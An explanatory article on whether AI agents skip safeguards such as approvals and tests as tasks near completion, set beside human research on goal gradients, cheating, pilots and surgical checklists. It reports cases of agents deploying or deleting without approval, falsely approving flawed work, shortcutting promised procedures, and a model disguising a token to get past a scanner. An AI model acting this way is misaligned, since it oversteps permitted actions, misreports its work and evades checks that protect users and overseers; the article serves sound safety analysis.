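# Does proximity to task completion make agents skip safeguards?

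## What nearness to completion and skipping a safeguard mean

AI agents are systems in which a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task over many steps by operating other software. The people who deploy them add safeguards, such as requiring the agent to run tests first, ask a person before deleting anything, and stop on request. Agents sometimes skip these safeguards, and they may skip more of them when a task is almost complete, much as people hurry over the last stretch of a job. Psychologists use the term "goal gradient" for people's tendency to put in more effort as they get closer to a goal. It is hard to test whether agents behave similarly, partly because "late in the task" and "skipped" can each mean several different things.

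### Agents and the records they leave

To its user, an agent looks like a chat window that carries out tasks. The user types a request, and a list of commands and results scrolls past, with occasional pauses for the user's permission.

The language model inside an agent only takes in text and puts out text, so it can't open a file by itself. The software around it, called the harness, does that in a loop described in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). The harness sends the model the current state of the work, searches the reply for a tool request, runs the tool, and sends back the result, until the task counts as complete. It also stores whatever carries over between sessions and enforces permissions, such as which commands need a person's consent. Some writers call the harness the scaffold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes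 that a few of them reserve "scaffold" for what exists before the run starts, and argues that the distinction breaks down in practice.

An agent is a model plus a harness, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also defines it. When an agent does something forbidden, the model produces the request and the harness carries it out, so a stricter harness might have blocked it.

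A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every message, tool call and result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, an agent can finish by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The same distinction applies to safeguards, since a trajectory can include a claim that a manager approved something when no manager did.

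At each step, the model receives only as much of the trajectory as fits in its context window, which is all the text it can draw on when producing its next output. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives a maximum of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the window fills up, the harness can replace the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. A complete log may still exist elsewhere. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the log is stored outside the window and the harness can retrieve parts of it. So a rule that the model read at the start may still be in the trajectory an hour later but missing from the window.

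### A release in 40 steps

Suppose an agent has to release a new version of a company's web application, and a competent run takes 40 steps, where a step is one tool call and its result. In steps 1 to 10, the agent reads the project's instructions and collects the changes. In steps 11 to 30, it builds the application, runs the tests and fixes what breaks. By step 36, it has written the release notes and installed the new version on a staging server, a copy of the live system that customers don't use. At step 37, it asks a named person for approval. At step 38 it deploys, at step 39 it checks the live site, and at step 40 it deletes a temporary password it created for the job.

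The approval is required because a file that the agent opened at step 2 prohibits deployment without a human's consent. Rules like this are ordinary. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a multi-turn test of agent safety, includes a deployment policy with a staging review, a safety sign-off and a human approval. The user mentions that the release is behind schedule, then asks for a change that would remove the human approval.

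Step 37 is an opportunity, meaning a point where a safeguard applies and the agent could skip it. The violation hazard is the chance of a violation at an opportunity, given no earlier violations.

### Four quantities that usually move together

If the agent deploys without asking when four steps remain, its nearness to completion may not be the cause, because elapsed length, remaining budget and time to a deadline could also affect its behavior. Work remaining is how much the agent still has to do before the task is complete, and the less work remains, the nearer the agent is to completion. Elapsed length is the number of steps, or the amount of text, since the task began. Remaining budget is how many steps, tokens or minutes the agent can still use before the harness cuts it off. Time to a deadline depends on the outside world, such as when customers expect the new version, and not on the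 remaining budget.

In a normal run, the remaining work, budget and time all shrink as the elapsed length grows, so any of these four changes could explain a skipped approval at step 37. But the quantities can vary independently. The table uses invented numbers to show this, changing one quantity at a time at the point when approval is due.

| Situation when approval falls due | Work remaining | Elapsed length | Remaining budget | Time to deadline |
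|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, with a limit of 60 steps | 4 steps | 36 steps | 24 steps | 20 minutes |
| The agent must repeat the last four steps for four more regions | 20 steps | 36 steps | 24 steps | 20 minutes |
| Failed builds added 60 steps; the run started earlier and had a higher limit | 4 steps | 96 steps | 24 steps | 20 minutes |
| The operator sets the limit at 42 steps | 4 steps | 36 steps | 6 steps | 20 minutes |
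| The company postpones the release by a day | 4 steps | 36 steps | 24 steps | 24 hours 20 minutes |

The third row is common in practice. Wang and colleagues distinguish the length a task requires from the length a run reaches, and note that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. This makes elapsed length hard to use as evidence, because long runs have often gone badly. An agent that has just spent sixty steps on broken builds differs from a fresh one in more than its step count. The reverse case also exists. A March 2026 Anthropic post on harness design described clearing the context window completely and starting a new agent from a written handoff. If this were done just before step 37, the new agent would have almost no history but the same four steps to go.

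Remaining budget can have its own effect on agents. Anthropic reports that some models began wrapping up work early as they approached what they took to be the limit of their context window, a habit called "context anxiety". An agent might do this at step 15 of 40, so nearness to completion can't be the reason. The habit was strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic found it gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so none of these effects should be treated as a fixed property of agents. The budget can influence several Claude models directly because, according to Anthropic's documentation, they receive a count of the tokens left after every tool call.

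In the release example, no such counter shows the agent how much work remains. The agent has to estimate this from a plan or a checklist, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues discuss a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was, copy it and start a server. The agent sent the question to the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. By its own account it was one message away from moving on, but the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. If nearness to completion affects an agent's choices, it presumably does so through the agent's estimate, so the work actually left matters only as far as the estimate reflects it.

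The same run shows that a step count reveals little about the work. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside it: sending the misdirected message and renaming a user account. Likewise, deployment at step 38 is just one of 40 steps, but it is the one customers notice.

### What a safeguard costs the agent

Safeguards differ in what an agent gives up by following them. Some, such as taking a backup or running tests, only cause delay. The tests might take ten minutes, and then the release goes ahead.

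Other people may end the task. The person who has to approve the release can refuse or be away. The clearest case is an order to stop, which developers ask models to accept. For example, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models states that Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent an appropriate person from stopping or pausing it.

A third kind comes after the main goal is met. At step 39 the new version is already live, so the user wouldn't think of checking the site and deleting the temporary password as part of the release. Skipping these steps has little immediate effect and is easy to overlook. They always come at the end, so a study that finds more skipped steps late in a task may only show that agents neglect clean-up.

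There is no sharp line between safeguards that delay an agent and those that may stop it from finishing. A failing test can block a release for a week, and an approver who answers within a minute delays the agent by only a minute. The distinction still matters a great deal for scoring. If the approver is away and one agent reports that the release is ready and stops, while another deploys, the scorer has to decide which of them did the job.

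Wang and colleagues write a task as $S = (G, I, \mathcal{A}, B)$, where $G$ is the goal condition, $I$ the conditions that must hold throughout, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of authorised actions and $B$ the budget. Task completion requires only that $G$ is true at the end, so an evaluation that records only $G$ would pass the agent that deployed without approval and fail the one that stopped. Policy-compliant completion also requires every action to belong to $\mathcal{A}$ and the conditions in $I$ to hold, which rules out the unapproved deployment. They also accept safe termination, in which the agent stops or hands the decision to someone else as the task's specification permits.

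Much of the recent testing concerns safeguards that an agent cannot obey and still finish the task. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses operations tasks that an agent cannot solve without breaking a documented constraint. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), the agent must similarly either follow a rule and stop short or break the rule and finish, and the harness prompts it again whenever it stops. These results apply directly to the case of the missing approver. They are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would skip a ten-minute test run, because it could run the tests and still finish the task.

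### Knowing, forgetting and doing it badly

The trajectory of an unapproved release shows a deployment with no approval before it. That alone doesn't settle what went wrong.

The agent may have skipped the safeguard knowingly. For a language model, "knowingly" can only mean that the text it produced around the violation shows that the safeguard was a factor in its choice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clear case. A scanner blocked a model's attempt to use an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while the program ran. The model stated, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it did this to get around the scanner.

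The agent may instead have forgotten the safeguard. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean an inbox and requires explicit approval before it deletes any email. The agent complies. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks it to resume cleaning without repeating the condition, and it starts deleting emails. Forgetting here can mean that compaction removed the rule from the context window, or that the rule is still there but no longer affects what the model does.

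To identify such cases, Shen and colleagues run two matched versions of a task, one that restates the rule in the current request and one that leaves it only in the earlier conversation. They count a case when the agent completes the first version safely and the second unsafely. This is a sensible test, since an agent that deletes emails even when the request restates the rule has some other problem. But model outputs vary from run to run, so a single mismatched pair could be due to chance.

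Doing a safeguard badly is the hardest failure to spot, because the trajectory contains something that looks like the safeguard. When Anthropic used Claude to check the quality of software that another agent had built, early versions of the checker found real problems, then reasoned that the problems didn't matter and approved the work. They also tested superficially. In the release example, an agent might run three of the two hundred tests and report that the tests passed, or send the approver a summary that omits the known bugs.

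Real trajectories don't always show why an agent skipped a safeguard. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026), an agent handles a building permit while a simulated user presses it to hurry because an occupancy deadline is close. The agent opens the source records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. It then writes a summary saying it found no blocking discrepancy, and closes the permit. Forgetting seems unlikely over three turns, but the published excerpt of the run doesn't show whether the agent misread the record or gave way to the user.

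An agent's promise to follow a procedure doesn't help much either. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) instructed models to open files one at a time with a particular tool. Claude Sonnet 4, now an older model, agreed in all ten sessions and took a shortcut in every one. Its agreement shows that the model had received the instruction, but not why it departed from it. The shortcuts were visible only in the log of tool calls.

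### Four explanations

Why might an agent that asked for permission at step 8 fail to ask at step 37? There are four main candidates.

- Nearness itself: a small amount of remaining work makes the agent more likely to skip a safeguard, even when everything else is the same.
- Lost rules: the agent read the rule long ago, and by now the rule has dropped out of its context window or stopped influencing its output.
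- Pressure to finish: an obstacle, a deadline or an instruction never to stop makes leaving the task incomplete costly, and the agent breaks the rule to avoid that cost.
- Weaker checking: the work looks finished, so the agent examines it less carefully or omits the check.

No organised group of researchers defends any one of these explanations, and those who study one often mention another. More than one can be true, even of a single run. For example, compaction might have dropped the approval rule at step 25, the release might be due in twenty minutes, and the staging copy might look perfect.

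These explanations make different predictions about the table. If nearness itself matters, the agent with four more regions to serve should skip the approval less often than the agent in the ordinary run. If the agent loses track of the rules, it should skip the approval more often after the sixty extra steps. If the deadline matters, its effect should fade when the company postpones the release. Weaker checking depends on how finished the work appears, which the table leaves out, but an experimenter could change this by leaving an obvious fault on the staging server.

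## Speed, risk and cheating as people approach a goal

The idea that being close to a goal in itself changes behavior comes from experiments on animals and people. Some measured how fast people work toward a goal, some how much risk they take, and some whether they cheat. The research on speed is the oldest, but it can't show whether people take more risks or cheat near a goal, because a person can hurry through the end of a job and still make every check.

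### Rats and coffee cards

In 1932 the behaviorist Clark Hull predicted that animals would move faster as they approached a goal. To test this, he used electrical contacts to time rats over each six-foot section of a straight runway that led to food. The rats ran faster as they got closer, as Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) recount in *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected*. In 1948 Brown stopped rats partway, measured how hard they pulled toward the food, and found that those stopped closer to it pulled harder.

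Evidence in humans took much longer to appear. Kivetz and colleagues knew of no earlier study that clearly showed a goal gradient in people's behavior, as opposed to measures like heart rate. Part of the difficulty, Urminsky told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, is that people often can't tell how much progress each step has brought. A café loyalty card avoids this problem because it shows exactly how many purchases remain.

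In one study, customers with a loyalty card earned a free coffee after ten purchases, and serial numbers on the stamps let the researchers track the timing of each purchase. On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first gap to the last. Customers filled a card in 24.6 days on average, compared with the 29.4 days they would have needed at their initial pace.

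A growing coffee habit does not seem to explain why these customers sped up. Kivetz and colleagues looked at 110 people who went on to fill a second card. Their average gap between purchases was 2.1 days at the end of the first card and 3.1 days at the start of the second, after which it shrank again. A growing habit would have kept the gap short. The reset also helps to separate nearness to the goal from elapsed length, since customers starting a second card had a longer history than before but were far from the goal again. Another 42 customers were paid a flat amount to carry a card that earned no reward, and they bought coffee less often as it filled up.

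The 20% figure comes only from finished cards, so it leaves out people who lost interest and stopped. When the researchers bought back 73 cards that customers were still carrying, they found no such speeding up. The estimate therefore applies to people who reached the goal and would be too high for everyone who started.

The pattern also appeared in a task closer to work. A music company gave internet users a $25 gift certificate for every 51 songs they rated, and each song took about four minutes. Users who needed more than one visit to earn a certificate visited more often and rated more songs per visit as they got closer to the 51st song.

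### The share of the distance that remains

Kivetz and colleagues summarised these results in a goal-distance model. If a reward requires $r$ units of effort in total and a person has completed $n_t$ of them by time $t$, the psychological distance to the goal is

$$d_t = \frac{r - n_t}{r}.$$

The variable $d_t$ is the share of the original distance still to go. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the goal, and in the model motivation rises as $d_t$ falls. Being four coffees away on a ten-coffee card ($d_t = 0.4$) therefore counts as further from the goal than being four away on a forty-coffee card ($d_t = 0.1$). Hull had seen something similar in rats, whose speeds on a 20-foot runway looked like a compressed version of their speeds on a 40-foot one.

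In the release example, an agent has four steps left out of 40, so its distance is 0.1. If 60 steps of failed builds also count toward the total, the distance falls to 0.04. The end would then seem closer, although the same four steps remain.

The model also allows for progress that isn't real. Adding the same number of free stamps, $\Delta$, to both the total and the completed part leaves the remaining purchases unchanged, but it shrinks the share:

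$$\frac{(r+\Delta) - (n_t+\Delta)}{r+\Delta} = \frac{r - n_t}{r+\Delta} < \frac{r - n_t}{r}.$$

To test this, the researchers randomly gave 108 café customers either an empty 10-stamp card or a 12-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so both groups needed to buy ten coffees. Customers with the empty card took 15.6 days on average, and those with the free stamps took 12.7. The medians were further apart, at 15 and 10 days. The difference is only just statistically significant, so we shouldn't rely too heavily on a single experiment of this size.

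Comparing the two cards separates two explanations of the coffee results. A perfectly calculating customer might also speed up near the end, since each purchase closes more of the remaining gap and the free coffee is closer, but would treat the two cards alike. People seem to respond to how far along they feel, which may be relevant to an AI agent that judges its progress from a checklist.

Calculation can't explain everything here. In *Forcing your luck*, Becker and van der Pligt (2015) studied games of pure chance in the laboratory and on a television show. Players put in more effort as the end of the game approached, even though effort couldn't help them win, and their own reports suggested that they did this unintentionally.

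### When effort sags or slows

Bonezzi, Brendl and De Angelis (2011), in *Stuck in the Middle*, found that motivation can be high at the start of a task and near the end, but lower about halfway. They explain this by whether people compare each step with what they have done or with what remains. In a ten-step task, someone who looks back sees step 2 double their progress, while step 6 adds only a fifth. Someone who looks ahead sees step 6 close a fifth of the remaining gap and step 10 close all of it. A person who starts by looking back and later switches to looking ahead will find the middle steps the least worthwhile.

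*Perceived Impact as the Underpinning Mechanism of the End-Spurt and U-Shape Pacing* attributes both the final spurt and the midway slump to the perceived impact of the current step. On this account, the familiar goal gradient occurs in people who measure their distance from the end, while those who keep measuring from the start should slow down throughout.

People may also coast. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reviews research in which people who judged that they had made enough progress eased off or turned to a competing goal. For example, a dieter pleased with the week's weight loss might order dessert. Coasting would slow people down and the goal gradient would speed them up, but either could lead someone to skip a final check, because the job already seems good enough or because they want to finish sooner.

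In *Make or break*, Zhang, Leng and Shenhav (2024) found that people slowed down near a goal even with a visible counter and money at stake. Participants named the ink color of color words, a standard test of concentration, in eight-second bursts. They earned money only if they got at least five answers right in an easy burst, or eight in a hard one. The 38 people analysed sped up over the first two trials, then slowed as they neared the target. Accuracy fell near the hard target but not near the easy one.

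That drop in accuracy looks a bit like carelessness close to a goal, but trials close to the hard target also came later in the burst, and Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out fatigue. Unlike with a coffee card, reaching the target didn't end the work, because every correct answer beyond it still earned money.

### Bets on the last race

The evidence on risk begins with a 1956 study by McGlothlin, which reported that bettors at several American racetracks favored longshots, horses that are unlikely to win but pay a lot if they do, more in the last race of the day than in earlier ones. Psychologists now call this the ending effect. An obvious explanation is that most bettors have lost money by then and want to win it back.

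McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2016), in *Are Longshots Only for Losers?*, tested this with students in a betting game. In each round, players chose between an even chance of winning or losing one point and a longshot with a 10% chance of winning nine points and a 90% chance of losing one. Both bets are worth zero on average, so the choice reflects only a taste for risk. Among 140 players over eight rounds, longshot choices were 19 percentage points more common in the last round than in the others. After accounting for a gradual rise over the game, the difference was 11 points.

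The second experiment better separates the effect of nearness to the end from that of the number of rounds already played. The researchers randomly assigned 254 players to a game of eight or ten rounds and warned them about the last round only just before it began. All the players had completed seven rounds of the same game when they reached round 8, but it was the last round for only half of them. In that round, 69% of players in the eight-round game chose the longshot, compared with 56% of those in the ten-round game. In a third experiment, with 224 players, small cash payments and odds from a real day of racing, the corresponding figures were 65% and 50%.

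Players who were ahead also took the last-round gamble, so chasing losses doesn't explain most of the effect, although the third experiment gave weak support to that explanation. Losses can affect risk-taking in other settings. In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* (Ballard, Yeo and colleagues, 2016), 20 people pursued two goals at once. They played safe when the goals were to achieve gains and took more risk when the goals were to avoid losses.

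*Motivated to Gain* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2019) found the ending effect again with a dice game. Players could invest up to five tokens in each of 11 rounds, with a one-in-six chance of receiving seven times their stake. Only half of them knew how many rounds there would be. In the last round, the informed players invested 1.31 tokens on average and the uninformed players 0.69. No other round showed a significant difference. The informed players took more risk, but this wasn't foolish, because the bet pays off on average.

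The laboratory results agree in direction, but the differences are modest and the samples small. In the third experiment of McKenzie and colleagues, the two groups also differed by 13 points in race 7, where nobody had predicted a difference, and in the opposite direction. This was probably noise, because a pilot with 273 people showed no such gap. Xing and colleagues describe their effects as relatively small and ask for replications.

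The evidence from real racetracks is weaker still. Snowberg and Wolfers analysed 678,729 American races from 1992 to 2001 and found only a small, statistically insignificant increase in longshot betting in the last race of the day. Earlier studies that found an effect covered about 42,000 races in total. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that experienced bettors may have learned to exploit the old pattern until it mostly vanished from the betting totals. That is possible, but with so many races, any effect left in the totals was probably small.

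The ending effect also differs in shape from a goal gradient. Longshot choices jumped in the final round, and in the second experiment they didn't rise steadily before it. A jump confined to the last step wouldn't affect an approval at step 37 of 40.

### Lying about a near miss

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) tested whether people lie more readily when they narrowly miss a goal. In each of seven one-minute rounds, 154 students made words out of seven letters. Some students only had to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words a round, and some of these also earned $2 each time they reached it. Afterwards the students checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The reports seemed anonymous, but an extra round gave each student a unique set of letters, which let the researchers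 match each report to the student's work.

Of the students told to do their best, 10.5% made at least one false claim, compared with 22.7% of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2% of those with a paid goal. The lies were concentrated in rounds where students had nearly reached the goal. Students with a goal who lied about some rounds and admitted failure in others averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly.

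In rounds with exactly eight valid words, students with a paid goal claimed success 16 times out of 33, those with an unpaid goal 10 times out of 29, and those told to do their best 4 times out of 27.

Honest mistakes would also cluster at eight valid words, because a student who wrote nine and missed that one was invalid would claim success in good faith. The do-your-best group gives a rough idea of how often such mistakes happen, and students with a goal made false claims two to three times as often. Schweitzer and colleagues also found that students in the goal groups falsely claimed success more often than they falsely reported failure, an imbalance that careless counting wouldn't produce.

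The researchers suggest that the pattern occurs because a small lie is easier to justify to oneself and a narrow failure is more painful to admit. Students also seemed to want a record that justified the money they took. Only one student took money for a round without claiming to have reached the goal, and that student took only $1.

This is good evidence that the margin of failure affects honesty, but it doesn't show whether the amount of work or time remaining does. The writing was over when the students filled in their reports, and they had at least 25 minutes to do it. A closer parallel in software would be an agent that passes 199 of 200 required tests and reports passing all of them, which could happen at any point in a task.

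### Cheating at the last chance

In *Cheating at the end to avoid regret*, Effron, Bryan and Murnighan (2015) found that the odds of cheating were almost three times higher at the end of a series than earlier. Their four experiments and small meta-analysis covered over 25,000 opportunities to cheat, faced by more than 2,500 people. Odds differ from probability, so if 10% of people cheated at an ordinary opportunity, tripling the odds would raise the figure to 25%, not 30%.

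*We're more likely to cheat when we think it's our last chance* (Fradera, 2015) describes an experiment in which 847 people predicted coin tosses in private and earned ten cents for each success they reported. The researchers couldn't catch any individual cheating, but a group that reports well over 50% successes must include people who lied. Some participants expected 13 tosses and others seven. On the seventh toss, those expecting more reported about as many successes as expected by chance, while those who thought it was their last reported significantly more. When the researchers then told the second group that there would be further tosses, it became honest again.

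That return to honesty is hard to explain by how long the task has gone on. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* proposes that pursuing one demanding goal after another uses up self-control, which leads to unethical behavior. But if seven tosses had used up people's self-control, they shouldn't have regained it on the eighth. Effron and colleagues found no support for this explanation, nor for the idea that people gradually lower their standards or feel they have earned the right to cheat. Their analysis pointed to regret about passing up the final chance to cheat. They also suggest that the effect may be limited to series of fewer than 20 opportunities.

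In contrast, Toure-Tillery and Fishbach (2012) argue in *The End Justifies the Means, but Only in the Middle* that people hold to their standards at the beginning and end of a series and relax them in between. Chicago Booth Review (2014) describes an experiment in which people proofread ten passages and privately flipped a coin before each one to decide between a short and a long version. About half reported getting the short version on the first, second and tenth passages, as chance would predict, but about 70% did on the sixth and seventh.

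In another experiment, each person had one chance to cheat. While participants colored in a series of pictures, a researcher pretended to forget having already stamped their progress card and offered a second stamp. People were more likely to accept it in the middle of the series than early or late. Workmanship followed the same pattern, with people who cut out five shapes cutting the first and last more precisely than the ones in between.

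The proposed reason is that people treat their first and last actions as better evidence of who they are than the ones in between. In the shape-cutting experiment, praise for the first or last shape raised people's opinion of their own skill more than the same praise for the middle one did.

Regret over a last chance should have caused a burst of cheating on the tenth passage, and concern for self-image should have kept people honest on the last coin toss, but neither happened. The rewards differed, since lying about a toss earned ten cents and lying about a passage saved some reading. People may resent work less when it is the last of it. Effron and colleagues also drew attention to the ending by changing how many tosses people expected. Neither difference clearly resolves the conflict, so this evidence is mixed on whether people cheat more near the end of a task.

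Toure-Tillery and Fishbach also report that the motivation to use proper means is independent of the motivation to reach the end, and follows a different pattern. If they are right, we can't predict whether someone would forge a stamp on a coffee loyalty card from how much faster they buy coffee as they near the tenth stamp.

### Interruptions close to completion

Many safeguards work by interrupting a task. In the release example, the agent has to stop and wait for a person just when the new version is ready to go live. Jhang and Lynch (2015), in *Pardon the Interruption*, found that people close to finishing a task felt they had less spare time at that moment, and were less willing to take on an otherwise attractive interruption, than people further from the end. *Impatience Over Time* proposes that people also grow more impatient toward the end of a wait, because their desire for closure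 increases.

According to Jhang and Lynch, completing a subgoal can also make people impatient with interruptions, even when it doesn't affect when the whole task will be done. This complicates the idea of "late in the task". In a 40-step release, the last few test runs and the last line of the release notes are endings too, so a person doing the job might resent an interruption at step 10 or step 30 as much as at step 37. Observers fail to anticipate this impatience, which makes it harder to decide where to put an approval step.

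Still, the people in these studies were free to turn down the appealing distractions. Doing so broke no rule and is often sensible when a task is nearly done. Their choices therefore don't show whether the same impatience would lead someone to ignore a required interruption.

### What was coming to an end

These experiments differ in more than the behavior they measured. "Near the end" meant a different thing in almost every one.

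| Study | Behavior measured | What was close or running out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kivetz and colleagues | Speed | Purchases or ratings needed for a reward | Faster near the reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Speed and accuracy | Correct answers needed for a reward | Slower near the target; less accurate if it was hard |
| Bonezzi and colleagues | Motivation | Distance to a goal | Can be lowest about halfway |
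| McKenzie and colleagues | Risk | Rounds of betting | More longshots in the last round |
| Xing and colleagues | Risk | Rounds of investing | Larger stakes in the last round |
| Schweitzer and colleagues | Rule-breaking | Words short of a goal, after work had stopped | More false claims after a near miss |
| Effron and colleagues | Rule-breaking | Chances to cheat | More cheating at the last chance |
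| Toure-Tillery and Fishbach | Rule-breaking | Tasks in a series | Most cheating in the middle |
| Jhang and Lynch | Willingness to be interrupted | Work on the current task or subgoal | Less willing near completion |

Skipping an approval with four steps to go helps an agent finish sooner, and without skipping it the agent might not finish at all. In most of the cheating experiments, cheating didn't help people finish. Lying about the seventh coin toss didn't shorten the session, and the students who lied about their words had no more words to write. The proofreading task comes closest, because choosing the short passage without permission saved work, and people in that task were about as honest at the end as at the beginning.

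The stakes were also small. Participants gambled points, cents and tokens, and their lies cost the experimenters a few dollars. By contrast, a safety check usually protects other people from serious harm. In cockpits and operating rooms, professionals have also trained to follow these checks every time.

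## Safety procedures near the end of human work

Researchers have counted how often pilots, surgeons and nurses skip written safety procedures, but most of these counts cover only one point in the work. Crews that usually ignore a rule just before landing might ignore a similar rule just as often in mid-flight. To show that being near the goal affects compliance, a study has to compare similar decisions close to the goal and far from it, and few field studies do.

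### Pressing on to the airport

Judith Orasanu, Key Dismukes and other psychologists at NASA's Ames Research Center studied accidents in which crews kept to their original plan after changed conditions required a new one. This is usually called plan continuation bias. For example, a crew that has prepared to land on a certain runway may land there even though a storm has reached it. Dismukes and colleagues suggested that the bias grows stronger as an activity nears completion.

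Pilots call this "press-on-itis". Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, cite an analysis that found it in 42% of 76 accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. That figure can't show whether the bias grows near the destination, because all 76 happened during approach or landing. The sample also leaves out crews that pressed on and landed without trouble. The analysts knew how each flight had ended, which tends to make a decision look worse than it did at the time.

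*An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) avoids these problems because it covers ordinary flights at a range of distances from the airport. Rhoda and Pawlak matched weather radar with the tracks of arriving aircraft near Dallas on nine stormy days in 1997. Each time an aircraft met a storm, they recorded whether the pilot flew through it or around it. The 1,952 encounters involved 1,279 aircraft.

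Pilots within 25 km of the airport flew through heavy weather in 90% of encounters (266 of 297), compared with 26% (157 of 611) farther out. Heavy weather means level 3 or above on a six-level American scale of rainfall intensity. Far from the airport, the strength of the storm predicted most of the pilots' choices, but near it they flew through strong and weak storms alike.

This difference is much larger than the laboratory betting experiments found, and the stakes were real. However, the study measures risk-taking more than compliance, because flying through a storm isn't the same as breaking a rule. Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots generally avoid level 3 and above, but it describes what pilots do without forbidding anything.

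Many other conditions change with distance from the airport. Rhoda and Pawlak didn't interview the pilots, but they list several possible reasons for the pattern. Near the runway, an aircraft has less room to move sideways without losing its place in the landing queue. The crew is busier, the onboard radar picks up more clutter from the ground, and the aircraft may be too low for the crew to judge how intense the storm is.

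Heavy workload was one of a few possible reasons the researchers could test. If it were to blame, pilots who had to make sharp turns before landing should have flown through storms more often than those who flew straight in. The rates were almost the same, at 85% for pilots who made sharp turns and 88% for those who flew straight in, although the second figure comes from only 16 encounters.

Whether another aircraft had recently flown the route seems to matter more. Near the airport, pilots flew through heavy weather in more than 90% of encounters when another aircraft had flown the route in the previous ten minutes, but in 43% of 51 encounters when none had. A good part of the overall 90% may therefore reflect reassurance that someone else got through. Pilots without a recent predecessor flew through heavy weather in 26% of encounters across all distances, so the rate may still rise somewhat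 near the airport, but 51 encounters is limited evidence.

Lateness also made a difference, even more than 25 km from the runway, where late pilots flew through heavy weather in 39% of encounters and other pilots in 18%. Rhoda and Pawlak counted a flight as late if it had already taken 15 minutes longer than scheduled when it came within radar range of Dallas. Time pressure can apparently increase risk-taking before the goal is especially near.

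In *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) called it surprising that pilots near airports often flew into storms, and compared them with pilots still en route. The comparison covers a wider range of distances from the airport, but the two groups also differ in altitude, and an aircraft at cruising height can sometimes fly over a storm.

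### Landings that crews should have abandoned

An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft's speed, path, rate of descent or settings are outside certain limits below a set height, often 500 or 1,000 feet. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing, climbs and tries again. Between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable. According to Blajev and Curtis, crews abandon only about 3% of these.

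This is very poor compliance with a rule meant to prevent the most common type of accident. But we can't tell from it whether compliance falls as landing approaches, because all of these decisions come in the last minutes of a flight and there is no earlier figure for comparison. The low rate is not inevitable, since a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100%.

The same project surveyed 2,340 pilots about unstable approaches they had flown. Some had recently landed from one such approach and gone around on another, and the researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots should recall. Pilots recalling a landing reported fatigue of 2.92 on a six-point scale, close to the 2.75 reported by those recalling a go-around. Tiredness therefore doesn't seem to explain why some crews continued.

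The groups differed much more in how dangerous the situation had seemed. Pilots recalling a go-around rated the risk at 4.20 out of six, while those recalling a landing rated it at 2.36. Both groups rated the influence of pressure from schedules and passengers' connections as low, though it was slightly higher for the pilots who landed. Most of the pilots who landed seem to have thought they could handle the situation, but a safe landing may also have softened their memory of the risk.

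One result counts against a simple effect of nearness. If the urge to land grew throughout the descent, crews should be least willing to go around when the approach becomes unstable late. Yet the aircraft had become unstable only after passing the set height in 23% of the recalled go-arounds, compared with 15% of the recalled landings. Late instability may be more alarming, or easier to remember. The events were about three years old on average, so this result is a reason to doubt the simple effect but doesn't rule it out.

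### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist, introduced in 2008, has three parts. The team does the sign-in before anaesthesia, the time-out before the first incision, and the sign-out before the patient leaves the operating room. Because the same team goes through all three, the checklist allows a rough comparison of early and late checks, although the checks differ.

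For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025), Møller, Sørensen and colleagues watched video of 45 operations in Copenhagen. Every team did the sign-in and the time-out, but nine teams skipped the sign-out. The patients' records listed a sign-out for 93% of operations, but teams did one in only 80%, so studies that rely on records may miss some omissions.

Teams that did the sign-out covered 57% of its items on average, compared with 47% for the time-out and 40% for the sign-in. This may be partly because the sign-out had only five items, while the sign-in had 15.

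Other hospitals show different patterns. Tan, Ngwayi and colleagues (2021), in *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observed 860 operations in China and cite a 2012 Chinese survey. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* covers 267 operations on children in Nepal and cites a study by Vogts and colleagues in which the sign-out hardly ever took place.

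| Operations | What the figures count | Sign-in | Time-out | Sign-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 45 on video | Teams that did this part | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| China, 860 observed | Average compliance with the items | 94.8% | 70.3% | 77.9% |
| China, 2012 survey | Full completion | 84.7% | 55.1% | 33.1% |
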